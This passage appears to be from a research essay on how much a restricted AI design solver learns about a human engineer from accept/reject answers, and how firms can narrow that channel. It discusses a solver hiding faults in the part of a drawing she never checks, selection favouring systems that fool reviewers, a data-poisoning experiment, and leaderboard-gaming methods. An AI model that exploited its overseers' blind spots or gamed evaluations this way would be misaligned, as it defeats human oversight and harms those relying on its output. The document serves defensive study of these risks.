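Suppose the engineer accepts A more often than B by a small gap $\Delta$, and both rates are near one half. With $n$ acceptance answers, half on each bracket, the solver can estimate the gap with a standard error of about $1/\sqrt n$. With $n$ linear duels, it estimates how often A wins, which is only $\Delta/2$ above one half, but the standard error is also halved, to about $1/(2\sqrt n)$. In both cases, the standard error equals the difference being measured at about $n=1/\Delta^2$. A gap of 0.1 therefore takes about 100 answers, and a gap of 0.01 about 10,000.

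Other models change the size of the gap. Sharma and colleagues require only that the curve from value to winning probability is never too steep or too flat. On their scale, the slope of the logistic curve stays between 0.20 and 0.25. Such a curve changes the gap, and therefore the number of answers, only by a bounded factor, so the number still grows as $\ln T$ or $\sqrt T$.

A constant factor can still matter a lot to a person. If she gives 5,000 answers a year, a result that would have taken her one year takes four if it needs four times as many answers.

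Acceptances can keep revealing things about the engineer long after the solver has found her favourite, when duels would no longer do so. When a dueling learner shows its favourite against itself, the result is a coin flip, which reveals nothing. Gajane and colleagues point out that a dueling learner that is confident of its choice has to give up getting information, and that ordinary bandits have no such bias. If the engineer accepts the favourite bracket nine times out of ten, each answer has 0.47 bits of entropy, and some of that may reflect her strictness that week or a change in her priorities.

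### Finding the best bracket takes less than knowing her

Regret depends only on which brackets the solver shows. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) works out how many bits of information the solver needs to choose them well. In Thompson sampling, the solver draws one set of goals at random from its current beliefs and shows whatever would be best under those goals. The draws vary less as it becomes surer, so it explores less over time.

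They define the information ratio for each round as

$$\Gamma_t=\frac{(\text{expected regret in round }t)^2}{\text{information gained in round }t\text{ about which option is best}}.$$

*Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning and Satisficing Thompson Sampling* (2017) describes this ratio as roughly the regret per bit of information. If the ratio stays below some limit $\Gamma$, a round can have high regret only if the learner also learns a lot about the best option, $A^*$.

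The bound on total regret then takes two steps. In each round the regret is at most the square root of $\Gamma$ times the information gained. By the chain rule, the information from all rounds adds up to at most the entropy of $A^*$, because nobody can learn more about the best option than there was to learn. Regret is largest when the information is spread evenly over the rounds, which gives

$$\text{Regret}(T)\le\sqrt{\Gamma\,H(A^*)\,T}.$$

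If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a bracket's average reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features, $\Gamma$ is at most $d/2$. Entropy here is in natural units, in which a bit is 0.69. For a catalogue of 1,024 brackets with 20 features, $\Gamma$ is at most 10 and identifying the best bracket takes at most 10 bits, so the expected regret over 1,000 rounds is at most 263 acceptances, or 26% of rounds. Over 10,000 rounds it is at most 833, or 8%. If the solver already knows that the best bracket is one of 16 equally likely ones, only 4 bits remain and the bound for 1,000 rounds falls to 166.

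An engineer's 1,000 answers on random brackets revealed about 38 bits about her 20 weights, and the total was still growing. A solver needs far less information to find her favourite, because it doesn't have to distinguish between the many sets of weights that lead to the same best bracket.

When the catalogue is very large, the solver doesn't need to find the exact favourite. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) shows that a "blurry" version of the unknown goals is enough for low regret. Identifying the best of a million brackets takes about 20 bits, but if the brackets fall into a thousand groups whose members she likes almost equally, identifying the right group takes about 10.

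An auditor has to worry about what the solver learns about the engineer, which may be more than it needs. Thompson sampling keeps beliefs about all of her goals, including the parts that don't affect which bracket is best, and updates them with every answer. Low regret therefore doesn't prove that the solver has learned little about her. It also doesn't prove that her answers taught the solver much. The regret bound shrinks to zero as the initial entropy does, so a solver that already has an accurate model of engineers could please her from the first day.

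### Counting yes-or-no answers against comparisons

*Efficient Ensemble Selection from Binary and Pairwise Feedback* (Neoh, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of answer by the number of questions they take. It studies an organisation that wants to choose a small team of AI systems from $m$ candidates by testing them on tasks from its own work. A binary question reveals whether a candidate solved a given task, and a pairwise question reveals which of two candidates did better on it.

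Learning everything about one task with $m$ candidates takes $m$ binary questions, or on the order of $m\log m$ comparisons. With 50 candidates, that is 50 answers against about 280, but the comparisons provide more than four times as many bits. If the learner only needs a candidate within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the worst-case lower limit for both kinds of feedback is a constant times $m/\varepsilon^2$ questions. With 50 candidates and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, that is 20,000 times the constant. As with regret, comparisons take more questions to learn the whole order, but the number grows no faster if the learner wants only a winner.

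The two limits use slightly different definitions of the best candidate. With binary answers it is the one that solves the most tasks, and with comparisons it is the one that does best against its toughest rival. In both cases the same question about the same task always gets the same answer, so the uncertainty comes from the variety of tasks. An engineer, by contrast, can give different answers about the same drawing.

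Neoh and colleagues also use steering to save questions, by testing new candidates only on tasks that the current team has failed. If the team fails 20% of tasks, comparing candidates to a given accuracy takes about a twenty-fifth as many tests of each candidate as it would if the team failed them all, because the number falls with the square of the failure rate. However, the learner has to go through about five tasks to find each failure. In their small experiments on question answering and model rankings, the method did as well as or better than non-adaptive methods on the same budget. A bracket designer that tried its new ideas only on jobs where she had discarded the standard designs would be doing much the same.

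### When answers are scarce

These guarantees are for long records, and an engineer doesn't give many answers. Interleaved Filter needs 320 duels to drop a bracket that loses 70% of the time, which would take her 16 working days at 20 duels a day. Fifty brackets make 1,225 pairs, and judging each pair once at that rate would take her about three months.

Wang, Sun and Li argue in *Preference is More than Comparisons* that even the best dueling bandit strategies remain inefficient when feedback is sparse, and that this has limited their use in practice. They suspect that a major cause is treating comparisons as independent. The basic method estimates how often A beats B using only duels between A and B, so if she prefers a 10 mm flange to an 8 mm one, the algorithm learns nothing about 10.1 mm against 7.9 mm.

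The usual fix is to fit a formula such as the logistic model to all the answers at once. Wang and colleagues object that a wrong formula gives wrong results, and that some people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can represent. They instead use each answer about one pair as evidence about similar pairs too, and adjust the margins of error to allow for this. Their analysis found that borrowing answers narrows the margins but can mislead if the pairs are less alike than they seem. Their method was competitive with others on tests in recommendation, design problems with several objectives, and choosing between a language model's responses.

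Auditors therefore have reason not to use dueling-bandit bounds to show that a channel is narrow, because the bounds describe how long certain algorithms take with little prior knowledge. A solver that already knows which brackets or which engineers are similar can learn the same things from far fewer answers, limited only by the entropy of those answers. Wang and colleagues also want the framework to accept richer feedback, including comparisons of single features and people's explanations of their choices. That may well be the best way to make up for scarce answers, but it would give a restricted solver the kind of information about people that an accept button was meant to keep out.

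## What a solver can do with a few bits

The engineer's few answers protect her only if a solver can't do much with a few bits. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, asked more generally how many bits of optimisation a system can gain by observing one bit, and *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* takes up his question. To measure optimisation, Wentworth imagined giving the system a random goal and letting it act. If someone can learn one bit about the goal from the result alone, the system has achieved one bit of optimisation.

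In the simplest case, one observed bit gives one bit of steering. Suppose a light comes on whenever a system's switch and a hidden coin disagree. A system that can't see the coin has no influence over the light, which is on half the time whatever the system does. Once it sees the coin, it can choose whether the light is on. Wentworth conjectured that an observed bit could never give more than one bit of steering.

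### A fifty-bit password

He then found a counterexample. Suppose a channel carries a million-bit message, but only if the sender includes the right 50-bit password. A system that doesn't know the password guesses it about once in $10^{15}$ tries, so it gets an average of about a billionth of a bit through per try. A system that has seen the password gets all million bits through. With a longer message, the same 50 bits would let even more through.

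The pseudonymous dr s (2023), in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, accepts the example but asks what else the system has to know. The post treats the world as a string of bits and the laws of nature as a list of operations on it. A password matters only if one of those operations works like a lock, and the system has to know how that lock works. In a world of a billion bits, specifying the position of one bit takes 30 bits. A rule that swaps one bit for another when a key fits has to specify four positions, which takes 120 bits, far more than the single bit it controls. But a rule that swaps a block of a million bits takes only about 140 bits, because it can state the pattern once. A few bits can therefore have a large effect, but only if the world already contains a suitable lock.

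If a firm sends every accepted drawing to its workshop, an engineer's acceptance is a single bit, but it makes the workshop cut steel to match every detail of the drawing. Suppose she always checks the same seven of a drawing's eight parts. Learning which part she skips takes 3 bits. A solver with a reason to hide faults, perhaps because of a bug in its objective, could then get any number of different faults past her by putting them in that part.

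### What theorems about control do and don't rule out

A well-known theorem seems to contradict the password example. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, studied controllers that make a physical system more predictable. They proved that

$$\Delta H\le \Delta H_{\text{blind}}+I(X;C),$$

where $\Delta H$ is the drop in the system's entropy, $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ is the largest drop that a controller could cause without observing anything, and $I(X;C)$ is the information that the controller has about the system's state. Each observed bit therefore raises the limit by one bit.

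*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* describes a game in which a computer picks a random string of five bits and a player submits her own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible. Its entropy is 4.94 bits if she sees nothing, 4.85 if she sees the first bit of the computer's string, 2.83 if she sees four bits, and 0 if she sees all five. The fifth bit therefore reduces the entropy more than the first four together. An auditor who sees that a solver's first few answers made little difference can't assume the same of the next few.

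The password example doesn't break the theorem, because $\Delta H_{\text{blind}}$ covers every possible starting situation, including a lock whose password never changes and a controller that happens to send it every time. That controller controls all million bits without observing anything, so the theorem's limit is a million and fifty bits, which is too high to be useful.

*Goal directed optimisation requires information* (2026) treats this as a general weakness. Its example is an agent that has to go outside equipped for the weather. An agent that stays at home every day makes the outcome perfectly predictable without looking at the sky, so the theorem can't show that an agent that gets its equipment right 99% of the time must know something about the weather. The post proves a version that does show this, by measuring how close the outcomes come to a chosen goal. Such results let an auditor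 infer from a system's performance that it has information, which supports Rohin Shah's point that a system whose outputs reliably pass must know something about people's preferences.

The auditor can bound the harm that information makes possible by counting records. After $k$ yes-or-no answers, the solver has seen one of at most $2^k$ possible records, and for each record it follows some plan that it could also have followed without seeing any answers. Its chance of success is at most the sum of those plans' chances without the answers, so it is at most $2^k$ times the chance of the best plan without them. Ten answers can raise a one-in-a-million chance to about one in a thousand, and fifty can raise the chance of guessing the password to near certainty.

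A small number of bits limits how much likelier a bad outcome becomes, but not how bad it is. That limit gives little protection when the blind chance of the outcome is already high, as with the engineer who skips one part in eight.

### What the solver already knows

The solver's chance of guessing right without any answers depends on what it knew beforehand. Suppose it learned from a large amount of human writing and already models 1,000 types of engineer. Picking out the right type takes about 10 bits. At 0.19 bits per answer, the rate in the example with the cheap and light goals, that requires at least 53 answers, or less than three days' work at 20 brackets a day. Singling out one person among everyone alive takes 33 bits, although most people's answers about brackets would be too similar to tell them apart.

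Once the solver has used 10 bits to identify a person's type, it can use everything in its model of that type, such as what people of that type skip when they are tired and which arguments persuade them.

A solver that starts with nothing has to build its types from the answers. In the example of the engineer with 20 mild tastes, 1,000 answers gave about 38 bits, which described one person's taste in brackets. To describe 1,000 types in as much detail, the solver would need about 38,000 bits, or a million answers. One engineer could never supply them, because she belongs to only one type. The solver would learn about her tiredness only if it affected which brackets she accepted.

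One experiment shows how much a language model can fill in from prior knowledge. AI safety researcher Owain Evans discussed it in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. His team added 90 harmless, non-political biographical facts to the model's training data, such as the person's favourite soup and composer. The model inferred whose facts they were, and after training it began to identify as Adolf Hitler. According to Qureshi, the data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit.

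Most of what made this result dangerous came from what the model already knew, so an auditor who looked only at the 90 facts would have missed the danger. An auditor who looks only at a log of acceptances could make the same mistake. The result doesn't measure how few bits are enough, though, because 90 facts written out in words take up far more than 33 bits, and Hitler is much better documented than any engineer.

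### Selection without learning

Even if the firm kept the solver from learning from the engineer's answers by never sending them to it, her answers would still decide which brackets reach the workshop. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposes a way to measure this selection in bits. He takes the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, then takes the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal. If the engineer accepts 30% of brackets, each delivered bracket has gone through $\log_2(1/0.3)$, or about 1.7, bits of selection.

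| Acceptance rate | Selection on each delivered bracket (bits) | Most the solver could learn per delivered bracket (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 8.1 |

Selection can make a fault more common if she doesn't notice it and it makes brackets more appealing. Suppose 5% of the solver's brackets lack a stiffening plate that they need because the pump vibrates, and the simulation doesn't test for vibration. These brackets look light and cheap, so she accepts 60% of them and 28% of the rest. About 10% of the brackets she accepts then have the fault, twice the share that the solver produces. At a 30% acceptance rate, selection can multiply the share of any kind of bracket by at most 3.3, so the fault could never affect more than 17% of the accepted brackets.

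The share also stays at 10% however many brackets she judges, because the solver doesn't change. If the solver learned from the same answers, it could propose brackets without the plate more and more often, until nearly all its brackets had the fault.

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* makes the same distinction about tests for AI systems. In its analogy, someone who needs a French speaker asks passers-by to translate a phrase, and the first person who can do it speaks French. Bob instead puts up a poster offering a million pounds to the first person who can say "I want a million pounds" in French. The first person to read it looks up the phrase and takes the money. Bob's test fails because people know what the test is and have a reason to pass it.

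The post concedes that selection with a weak test doesn't help much either. If 1% of candidate systems are safe and safe ones are twice as likely to pass, only about 2% of those that pass are safe. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that training objectives already contain many signals that correlate with good behaviour, so the line between training and testing is less clear than it looks. It adds that developers' ability to measure a system depends on what they keep out of its training. This gives the firm a reason to withhold some of the engineer's verdicts from the solver, so that they can serve as an independent check.

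### Pressure from the outer loop

Kumar and Garrabrant describe how selection can affect a solver that has no human model and never sees a verdict. If the solver produces a strange or flawed design in a test, its developers will probably reject the design and try to fix the solver. Over many versions, this favours solvers whose outputs fool the people who check them. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimisation. They consider it weaker than the optimisation inside a system that models people and aims at their approval, partly because the optimisation inside the system happens more often.

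How much more often depends on how the firm works. Suppose the developers build eight versions of the bracket designer each month and keep the one whose brackets the engineer accepts most. Each choice applies 3 bits of selection, which adds up to 36 bits a year. If she gives 5,000 answers a year and they all reach the solver, they can carry up to 5,000 bits, far more than the outer loop's 36. But some companies update their products much faster. Cursor, for example, has a new version of Tab every two hours or less. A firm that kept the better of the old and new versions each time at that pace would apply more than 4,000 bits of selection a year.

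Even 36 bits can matter if each version builds on the last. By the counting argument, 36 bits can make a rare kind of system up to 69 billion times more likely. The developers would reach that limit only if each small step towards such a system already won more acceptances, which is roughly how evolution works. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* uses evolution and markets as examples of slow outer processes that shape faster learning inside them. Bankruptcy gives a company very little information, but over time it determines which companies survive.

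In that essay the outer process responds to actual failure, such as a company's bankruptcy, whereas the engineer's approval is only her judgement of a drawing. A firm that already plans to choose between versions could do so by how many brackets crack in use, but it would have to wait longer for the results.

Counting versions also leaves out what the developers contribute. A developer who notices that the engineer discards untidy drawings might write a routine that tidies them. That adds his understanding of the engineer to the solver, even though the solver received no bits from the accept button.

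Outer-loop pressure does have an advantage that doesn't depend on how often developers apply it. A solver that survived because it happens to draw neatly hasn't learned that the engineer likes neat drawings, so unlike a solver that modelled her, it probably couldn't use that fact in a new situation.

### High scores without skill

Machine-learning contests are a documented case of coarse feedback producing good scores without skill. Kaggle, a website that hosts them, asks contestants to predict a label for each example in a set. It keeps the true labels secret, scores every submission on some of them, and publishes a ranking. Scores on the remaining labels determine the winner at the end.

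Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how a contestant could climb the public ranking without looking at the examples:

1. Submit many random lists of 0s and 1s.
2. Keep the lists that got at least half of the labels right.
3. For each example, predict whatever most of the kept lists say.

Each kept list is, by luck, right on slightly more than half of the scored labels, and the vote combines these small advantages. With $k$ submissions and $n$ scored labels, the final list beats guessing by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{k/n}$. Blum and Hardt simulated a contest with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. After 1,000 random submissions, the final list should get about 61% of those 4,000 right, but still only half of the other 8,000.

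The method uses one bit per submission, as much as an accept button can give. The final list carries only about 140 bits of information about the 4,000 labels, far below the 1,000 bits that the feedback could have carried, but enough for a good score. Kaggle rounds its scores to five decimal places, but this doesn't stop the attack, which works with any error in the scores up to $1/\sqrt n$, or 1.6 percentage points here.

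The same could happen if the firm tested every version of its bracket designer on the same 200 jobs. The developers would keep the versions that happened to please the engineer, which would raise the acceptance rate on those jobs but might not raise it on new ones. If they had instead found a lasting habit of hers, such as ignoring the underside of a drawing, the acceptance rate would rise on new jobs too, but the brackets would be no better.

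In practice, people seldom exploit a leaderboard so thoroughly. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest on photo quality and found that public and final scores differed by no more than chance would explain. They suggest that contestants may avoid overfitting by using the public score only to check whether their latest attempt is clearly better than their best so far.

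Companies with more at stake have selected more aggressively, using human votes. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by asking people which of two answers is better. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let a few companies test several versions in private and publish only the best score. In simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. If the scale follows the usual chess convention, a chatbot with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their matchups. Tests on the real site showed that submitting several versions can help even if they are identical, because a company can pick the luckiest score without training a model on the votes.

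Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, gives a contestant a new score only when it beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. The proof that this works relies on counting the possible histories of feedback. With 1,000 submissions and a margin of five percentage points, there are at most about $2^{358}$ histories, compared with about $2^{12{,}000}$ possible if the site reported every score in full. The chance that some submission gets a misleading score is at most the number of histories multiplied by the chance for one fixed submission. The same argument limits what a solver can do with $k$ answers. In the simulated attack, the Ladder's error stayed about as small as luck alone would produce.

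*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends judging contestants only on examples for which the site never reported a score. For the bracket designer, the engineer would judge the final version on jobs that no earlier version had attempted.

### How much care an accept button needs

There are good reasons to guard an accept button less carefully than a library of human writing, although Kumar and Garrabrant's all-or-nothing view of human modelling, taken strictly, would require guarding both equally.

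A solver that starts with no information can learn only a little from the button. After 5,000 answers, a year's work, it would have about 60 bits about the 20 tastes of the engineer in the earlier example, and nothing else about people to combine them with. It may well learn more from the job descriptions and price lists. Withholding the answers also wouldn't stop selection on the outputs, as long as someone checks the brackets before the firm builds them. The solver would keep proposing brackets that the engineer doesn't want, and developers might then turn to edits or human writing, which reveal much more.

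These reasons are much weaker for a solver that learned from human writing, because 10 bits might be enough for it to find a detailed model of her. A few dozen answers given to such a solver need more care than several thousand given to one without that training. Developers who can protect only one thing should therefore probably protect the training data rather than the accept-or-discard button.

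Some answers also matter more than others. If the engineer discards a bracket because it costs too much, the solver learns about her taste. If she accepts a bracket with a fault the solver can recognise, it learns what she overlooks. The firm can prevent many of these acceptances by improving the simulation, for example by adding a vibration test. Those faulty brackets would then never reach her, so the solver couldn't learn from her answers that she overlooks such faults.

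## Setting a limit and checking it against the record

Better automatic tests keep some of the most revealing brackets away from the engineer, but the firm still has to decide how much her other answers may reveal. Suppose she judges 500 brackets in a month and accepts 30% of them, so 150 go to the workshop. At that rate, each answer can carry at most 0.88 bits, so the month's answers can carry at most about 440 bits. If each answer reveals 0.19 bits about her goals, as in the example with the cheap and light goals, the month's answers reveal about 95 bits.

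The 95 bits are a placeholder until the firm has fitted a response model, because the figure comes from an example in which she accepted 55% of brackets. Multiplying also ignores the overlap between answers. The rough estimate for the engineer with 20 mild tastes is about 29 bits in the first month and only about 9 more in the second.

The right limit depends on what the firm fears and what the solver was trained on, so no formula gives it. If the solver was trained on a large amount of human writing, 10 bits could pick out one of 1,000 types of engineer, so the firm might allow 5 bits a month. At 0.19 bits per answer, the engineer would reach that limit by her 27th bracket. If the solver was trained only on mechanics problems, the firm might allow 100 bits, or about 12 bytes.

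A limit of 100 bits lies between the estimate and the ceiling. If the ceiling were below the limit, the firm could stop checking without knowing how the engineer decides. If the estimate were above the limit, the firm would have to narrow the channel. As it is, the firm can either lower the ceiling to under 100 bits or find out whether 0.19 is right.

A limit in bits doesn't protect every secret. It takes only 3 bits to record which of a drawing's eight parts the engineer never checks, so that fact fits within either budget. *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, by Larian, Belsare and colleagues, looks at the same problem from the robot's side, comparing two ways for a robot to judge whether it has received enough feedback. One measured how far the robot's uncertainty had fallen, and the other estimated how much worse its behaviour might be than the best possible. The second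 was more reliable across demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and presses of a stop button. A firm could likewise add a limit on how well anyone can predict the engineer's verdicts from her record.

### Ways to narrow the channel

The firm can reduce the number of answers, blur them or withhold them.

| Change | Ceiling for the month (bits) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 440 | None |
| Automatic checks remove 300 of the 350 brackets she would discard | 160 | Someone has to write the checks, which may remove brackets she would have liked |
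| At most two tries per job | 225 | About half of the jobs go to a human designer |
| One total for every 20 brackets | 110 | The solver doesn't learn which brackets she accepted |
| One total for every 100 brackets | 33 | The same, and the solver notices improvements later |
| No memory between jobs | 440, but about 3 per job | The solver repeats its mistakes |
| A quarter of the answers flipped at random | 80 | The solver needs about four times as many answers |
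| No answers returned | 0 | The solver doesn't improve from her verdicts |

Automatic checks are the most attractive of these because they also save the engineer's time. With 300 bad brackets removed, she sees 200 and accepts 75% of them. The checks contain some of the firm's preferences, such as a maximum price, but the firm has written those down and knows what it is telling the solver. A filter that learned from her past verdicts might remove more bad brackets, but it would be a model of her, and the solver could learn about her from what the filter lets through.

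A limit on retries reduces the total number of bits but does not make the solver any less dependent on her. With two tries per job, she accepts a bracket for 51% of the 150 jobs, and each accepted bracket still reveals up to 2.9 bits. The firm could instead ask for ten brackets per job in advance. She would look through them until she found one she liked, and she would find one for 97% of the jobs. The solver would not need to know where she stopped.

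Delaying the verdicts limits what the solver learns less than reporting only totals does. If the solver receives all 500 verdicts at the end of the month, the ceiling is still 440 bits, but the solver can no longer use one verdict to choose the next drawing. The delay helps most if she is very consistent, because that is when choosing drawings this way saves the solver the most answers. Totals remove much more information, but a solver that fills a batch with near-copies of one design can learn from the total how much she likes it. The firm should therefore randomly mix brackets from different jobs before counting.

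If the solver has no memory between jobs, it still receives the same number of bits over the month, but no single run holds more than a few. This limit holds only if the developers don't train the next version on the log. If the firm never returns answers, it must also avoid revealing them by repeating jobs.

### Flipping some of the answers

Randomised response is a survey technique from the 1960s for questions that people may not want to answer truthfully. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014), which describes a system Google used to collect statistics from its Chrome browser, explains the technique with the question "Are you a member of the Communist party?" Each person secretly flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands tails. If it lands heads, she flips a second coin and answers yes or no according to the result. Her answer is true 75% of the time, so a yes doesn't prove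 that she is a member.

The engineer's computer could do the same. It sends her true verdict to the workshop and gives the solver a copy, which it flips one time in four. By the formula for a noisy yes-or-no answer, the copy can carry at most

$$1-H(0.25)=0.19\text{ bits}$$

about her verdict, and so at most that much about her. (It is a coincidence that this equals the 0.19 bits in the two-goal example.) The ceiling for 500 answers is 94 bits at any acceptance rate and about 80 at 30%. Both are below the limit of 100.

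In the two-goal example, flipping changes her chance of accepting bracket A from 80% to 65% under one goal and from 30% to 40% under the other. This reduces the information in one answer from 0.19 bits to about 0.05, and the monthly estimate from 95 bits to 23.

| Answers flipped | Ceiling per answer (bits) | Two-goal example, per answer (bits) | Two-goal example, per month (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
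| None | 1 | 0.19 | 95 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 0.12 | 60 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 0.05 | 23 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 0.007 | 4 |

Differential privacy states this kind of protection as a guarantee. In its local version, which applies before the data leaves the person's computer, a method is $\varepsilon$-private if

$$P(\text{report}\mid\text{one true answer})\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{report}\mid\text{another true answer})$$

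for every report and every pair of true answers. With a quarter of the answers flipped, the solver receives "accept" with probability 0.75 if she accepted and 0.25 if she didn't. The ratio is 3, so $\varepsilon=\ln 3$, or about 1.1. One report can therefore multiply or divide the solver's odds on any theory about her by at most 3. A solver that was undecided between two theories can become at most 75% sure of one.

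*Information Contraction under (ε,δ)-Differentially Private Mechanisms* (Nuradha, George and Hirche, 2026) cites an earlier result that such a method shrinks the gap between two cases to at most $(e^\varepsilon-1)/(e^\varepsilon+1)$ of its original size, which is one half when $\varepsilon=\ln 3$. That is why a gap of 50 percentage points between the cheap and light goals became 25. For small gaps, information falls with the square of the gap, so halving the gap leaves about a quarter of the information.

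Nuradha and colleagues extend the result to methods that sometimes fail, with $\delta$ as the allowance for failure. If a bug makes the engineer's computer skip the randomising step for one answer in a hundred, the share of the gap that survives rises only from 50% to 50.5%.

Researchers have applied the same flipping to comparisons. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (2023) uses it to protect the choices from which a program estimates people's values, and *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) uses it for preference labels in training. In both, each label stays unflipped with probability $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$. *DP-Dueling* (2024) adds privacy protection to dueling bandits, which previously had none. These methods are designed to learn well despite the noise, so they show that a solver that knows the flipping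 rate can correct for it.

### How repeated questions undo the protection

If the solver shows the engineer the same bracket five times and her computer decides separately whether to flip each answer, the majority of the five recorded answers matches her true verdict 90% of the time. Erlingsson and colleagues calculate that if 75 of 100 recorded answers are "yes", the odds are $3^{50}$ to 1 in favour of yes, so the true answer is no in only about one case in $10^{24}$.

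Erlingsson and colleagues' remedy is to randomly flip the answer once, store the result and reuse it whenever the same question comes up. (Their full system also randomly flips the stored answer each time it sends it, to make people harder to track.) This works well if the true answer doesn't change, but it protects less if different questions have related answers. Their extreme example is asking people to report their age in days every day. Similarly, a solver could ask an engineer about flanges of 10 mm, 10.1 mm and 10.2 mm. The engineer probably feels the same about all three, but each gets its own stored answer, so the solver can average them to estimate the engineer's true preference.

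In differential privacy, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up over separate reports. For 500 answers at 1.1 each, the total is about 550, which guarantees almost no privacy. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) describes the same problem in a real product. Each item a user's computer sent had an $\varepsilon$ of 1 or 2, but the system allowed a total of up to 16 a day across four applications. At 16, a day's reports could change the odds that a claim about the user is true by a factor of nearly nine million.

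Repeating questions doesn't raise the ceiling of 94 bits, which already counts all 500 answers, but it lets the solver use those bits on one question. Flipping also hides less in the long run than the monthly figures suggest. Over a year of 6,000 random brackets, the engineer with 20 mild tastes would reveal about 63 bits without flipping and 43 with it. With flipping, the solver would need four times as many answers to learn the same amount.

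The surveys that this technique came from were meant to hide individuals while still measuring the population, whereas a firm with a restricted solver may want to hide both. If 40% of the answers are acceptances after flipping, the estimated true rate is $2(0.40-0.25)$, or 30%. With 10,000 answers from 500 engineers, this estimate has a standard error of about one percentage point. A solver could still learn what engineers generally accept, so the firm should keep the engineers' records separate as well as flip the answers.

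### Predicting answers that the predictor hasn't seen

The firm can check its estimate by training a program to predict the engineer's verdicts.

1. The auditor takes the log exactly as the solver receives it, sorts it by time, and sets aside the last fifth.
2. On the earlier four fifths, the auditor trains a predictor that gives each bracket a probability of acceptance.
3. For each answer in the last fifth, the predictor's cost is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to what she actually did.
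4. The auditor calculates the same cost for a program that always predicts her acceptance rate.
5. The difference between the two average costs is the number of bits the predictor saves per answer.

If she accepts 30% of brackets and the predictor gives one a 70% chance of acceptance, its log loss is 1.22 bits lower than that of always predicting 30% when she accepts the bracket, and 1.22 bits higher when she discards it. Always predicting 30% gives an average loss of 0.88 bits per answer, so a predictor with an average loss of 0.69 bits improves on it by 0.19 bits.

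In the two-goal example, this saving equals the information an answer gives about the engineer's goal. A predictor given her goal needs an average of 0.80 bits per answer, compared with 0.99 for one that uses only the acceptance rate, which is a saving of 0.19 bits. The two quantities are equal because her answer gives as much information about her goal as her goal gives about her answer.

With real brackets, the saving also includes whatever any competent engineer would have decided. To separate out that part, the auditor can train a second predictor on her colleagues' verdicts and see how much the first predictor adds.

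Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, ran this kind of test on about 66,000 accepted and rejected code suggestions from 113 programmers at a large technology company. They trained a small neural network on the earliest 80% of the record and tested it on the rest. The network had twelve inputs, including the share of suggestions the programmer had accepted in the past week, and correctly predicted 97.3% of the decisions in the test set.

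That result is less impressive than it sounds. Programmers accepted only about 10% of the suggestions, so a program that always predicted rejection would have been right 90% of the time. Using the overall acceptance rate as the probability for every suggestion leaves about 0.46 bits of uncertainty per answer. The network's reported errors imply that its predictions removed about 0.30 bits of that, or two thirds.

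When Jiang and colleagues removed the inputs about each programmer's habits, accuracy fell to 90.3%, and the saving works out at about 0.17 bits. Nearly half of what the network predicted therefore depended on who was answering, and most of that came from one number, the programmer's own acceptance rate. This is direct evidence that a record of acceptances can support a human model. An auditor who copies this design must ensure that the weekly window ends before the answer it helps to predict, or the saving will be too high.

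A single engineer's record is much smaller. If the auditor trains on 400 of her month's answers and tests on the other 100, the saving has a standard error of about 0.07 bits per answer, using the spread in the two-goal example. A measured 0.19 could easily be a true 0.33, or about 160 bits a month. Showing that the true figure is below 0.20 would take around 19,000 held-out answers, more than three years of her work. Flipping a quarter of the answers is the better choice because its ceiling of 94 bits doesn't depend on the test, and the firm can't show in time that the original channel is under 100 bits.

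### What a weak predictor misses

The saving depends on the predictor as well as the engineer. Suppose the drawings show flanges from 5 to 15 mm and she accepts only those between 8 and 12. A formula in which thicker flanges are always better or always worse can't represent this, so it saves nothing. A formula that allows a favourite thickness in the middle saves almost all of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty.

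Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information in a way that takes account of this. They fix a set $\mathcal V$ of predictors that someone is able to use. The usable information that $X$ gives about $Y$ is the drop in the best achievable cost when those predictors may look at $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=\min_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathrm E[-\log f(Y)]-\min_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathrm E[-\log f(Y\mid X)].$$

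The first term covers predictions made without $X$, and the second covers predictions made with it. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information.

An encrypted message, for example, contains all the information in the original text, but someone who can't decrypt it learns nothing from it. Decrypting it increases the usable information but not the ordinary mutual information, so the data processing inequality still holds for mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about the internal data of AI systems, which can contain a lot of information about something in a form that a simple program can't use.

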